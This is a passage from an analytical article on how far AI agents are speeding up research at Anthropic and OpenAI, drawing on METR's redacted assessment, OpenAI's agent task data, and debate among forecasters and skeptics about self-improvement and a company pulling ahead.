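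The employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing.

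AI can make coding 12 times as fast while making the whole project only about twice as fast. Suppose coding takes up half of a project, and the other half, waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. The project then takes 54% of its original time (0.5/12 + 0.5), so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

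METR also says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic's public scores have risen in a roughly straight line since then. If AI's share of the speedup has grown from small to about 80% while the pace stayed the same, the other causes must have weakened at about the same rate. That could have happened if, for instance, the easy gains from reasoning training ran out as agents improved. Alternatively, the scores may be too noisy to show a change in pace. METR had much better evidence than outsiders do, but outsiders can't check how it reached the 80% figure.

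METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this finding. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the assessment significant, noting that AI appears to be helping researchers build better AI faster and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because, among other reasons, the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But it also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

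### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which readers would need to judge whether a self-improvement loop is getting stronger.

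Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster."

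The explanation is evidence about where gains arise, because it suggests that Anthropic thinks one developer's improvements would work for another. Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that they would not. If Anthropic is right, Hanson was right that the knowledge could spread, and Yudkowsky was right that a leading project would keep it private. The leader's advantage would last only until rivals hired the right people or found the same methods themselves. But Anthropic could be wrong about how much rivals would gain, and a company about to sell shares to the public has ordinary reasons to keep its methods secret.

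Secrecy also means the public learns about the pace later. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

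In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, and of where it stood against its safety policy, in the coming weeks.

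METR's independence has some limits too. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR also disclosed that a team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. Neither fact gives much reason to distrust the main estimate, but readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgment when most of the evidence is secret.

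### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace but much more about what its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, reports that until June, agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI considered this enough to say that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

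In November, OpenAI published an update with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An automated classifier estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, so part of the improvement might not come from better models.

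Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 35% of tasks launching one. They succeeded at 29% of tasks building environments for training and testing models and 25% of tasks writing software for running models, two kinds of work close to the center of AI development. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

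The figures look less impressive when agents must succeed reliably. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The equivalent figure is about nine minutes in a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show how fast Google's agents are improving. Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates of this task length are about 33 times higher than OpenAI's data indicate and 41 times higher than Google's data indicate.

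An agent can save time even if it often fails, as long as people can spot the failures easily. OpenAI's researchers appear to find agents useful. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the company's list prices, up from $600 in mid-August. The same Russian account of the report describes a survey that asked 101 employees what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical and the answer flatters the company, but 40% of a team would be a large sacrifice.

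### People still choose the direction

OpenAI also asked researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of these ideas and AI only with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

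The interviews rely on memory, and people may overrate their own part in a conversation. Even so, the change between two models released about two months apart is suggestive. One researcher believed that people still had better ideas but had no confidence that this would last long.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. OpenAI's data are consistent with this, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August. An unreleased system could be further along than any disclosed one. Sarma and colleagues also note that no leading developer systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements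 began as AI's ideas. OpenAI has begun to address the last of these through interviews.

The loop at both companies therefore consists of people, agents, code and chips. A researcher has an idea, agents build and monitor the experiment, and the result goes into shared code that other people and agents start from. Much of this is ordinary cumulative learning. At OpenAI, several teams that used to help colleagues with failed experiments have seen attendance at their office hours fall, and one has stopped holding them. Researchers now take their problems to an agent, which presumably answers at once, but they may have fewer chances to learn what their colleagues are doing.

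If each company counts as one system, all of this fits the single-system account, because each new model makes the company somewhat better at producing the next, even though no single AI improves itself. The shadow evaluations, in which agents failed at open-ended research, suggest that removing the people would still stop this process or slow it greatly. The companies also take much from outside, including the published methods that both began with. Neither METR nor OpenAI estimates how much of recent progress came from such borrowing, so their figures show that a company is speeding up but not how much it depends on outside work.

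Private access to new models could become the main advantage. Anthropic's staff use models that rivals can't rent, with far more computing power than an ordinary customer could afford. But the head start may be short. dprkay thinks two of the unreleased models in METR's data are versions of models that Anthropic also released. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. The newest model, Model 4, had no released counterpart and may be further ahead.

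### How forecasters read the evidence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how a speedup inside one company could turn into a lead. A fictional American company called OpenBrain progresses faster than its competitors by keeping its best AI for its own research, and it uses each new model to speed up further. A Chinese rival stays close largely because spies steal a model's parameters. The scenario is a good illustration of the single-system account, although the theft spreads some of the gains beyond one company.

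METR's estimate persuaded many forecasters to expect automation sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly every task before 2028.

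Mowshowitz reports similar reactions from Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more.

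These forecasts are about when AI will automate research, but concluding that one company will pull ahead requires a further assumption. If OpenAI and Google get the same benefit from their own agents a few months later, the whole frontier could move twice as fast while several companies stay close together. METR examined only one company, so its estimate cannot settle whether one will pull ahead.

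Naam objects that the forecasts rely on benchmarks that look much less like real work each year. Between June and October, the tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew in length much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict. This is a strong objection to using those benchmarks to predict when agents will work alone, but a weaker one to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, because half-reliable assistants may still double the output of the people who supervise them.

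Another group of skeptics expects AI's gains to depend on the wider economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate improvements in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. They expect the changes to take decades, because organizations adapt slowly and because AI has to learn many jobs through real use, where mistakes can be serious. Self-driving cars, for example, improved through years of driving on public roads, and thinking in a laboratory could not have replaced all of that driving.

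Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a related argument in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, before co-founding Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work rather than research. They argue that research requires such broad abilities that a system able to do everything a researcher does could also do most other office jobs. They therefore think AI would already be spread through the economy by the time it fully automated research.

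AI research can speed up before the rest of the economy does, because a laboratory can test a new training method on its own chips without waiting for a hospital or a bank to change its procedures. Anthropic has sped up while most of the economy has barely reorganized around AI. But a laboratory needs customers to pay for more chips, and it may need experience from their workplaces to build AI that can handle less well-specified tasks. Erdil and Barnett's view would look much weaker if agents began choosing and running a laboratory's research while still failing at ordinary office work. So far, agents do best at a narrow set of research chores, and at OpenAI they still fail at most of the software work those chores depend on.
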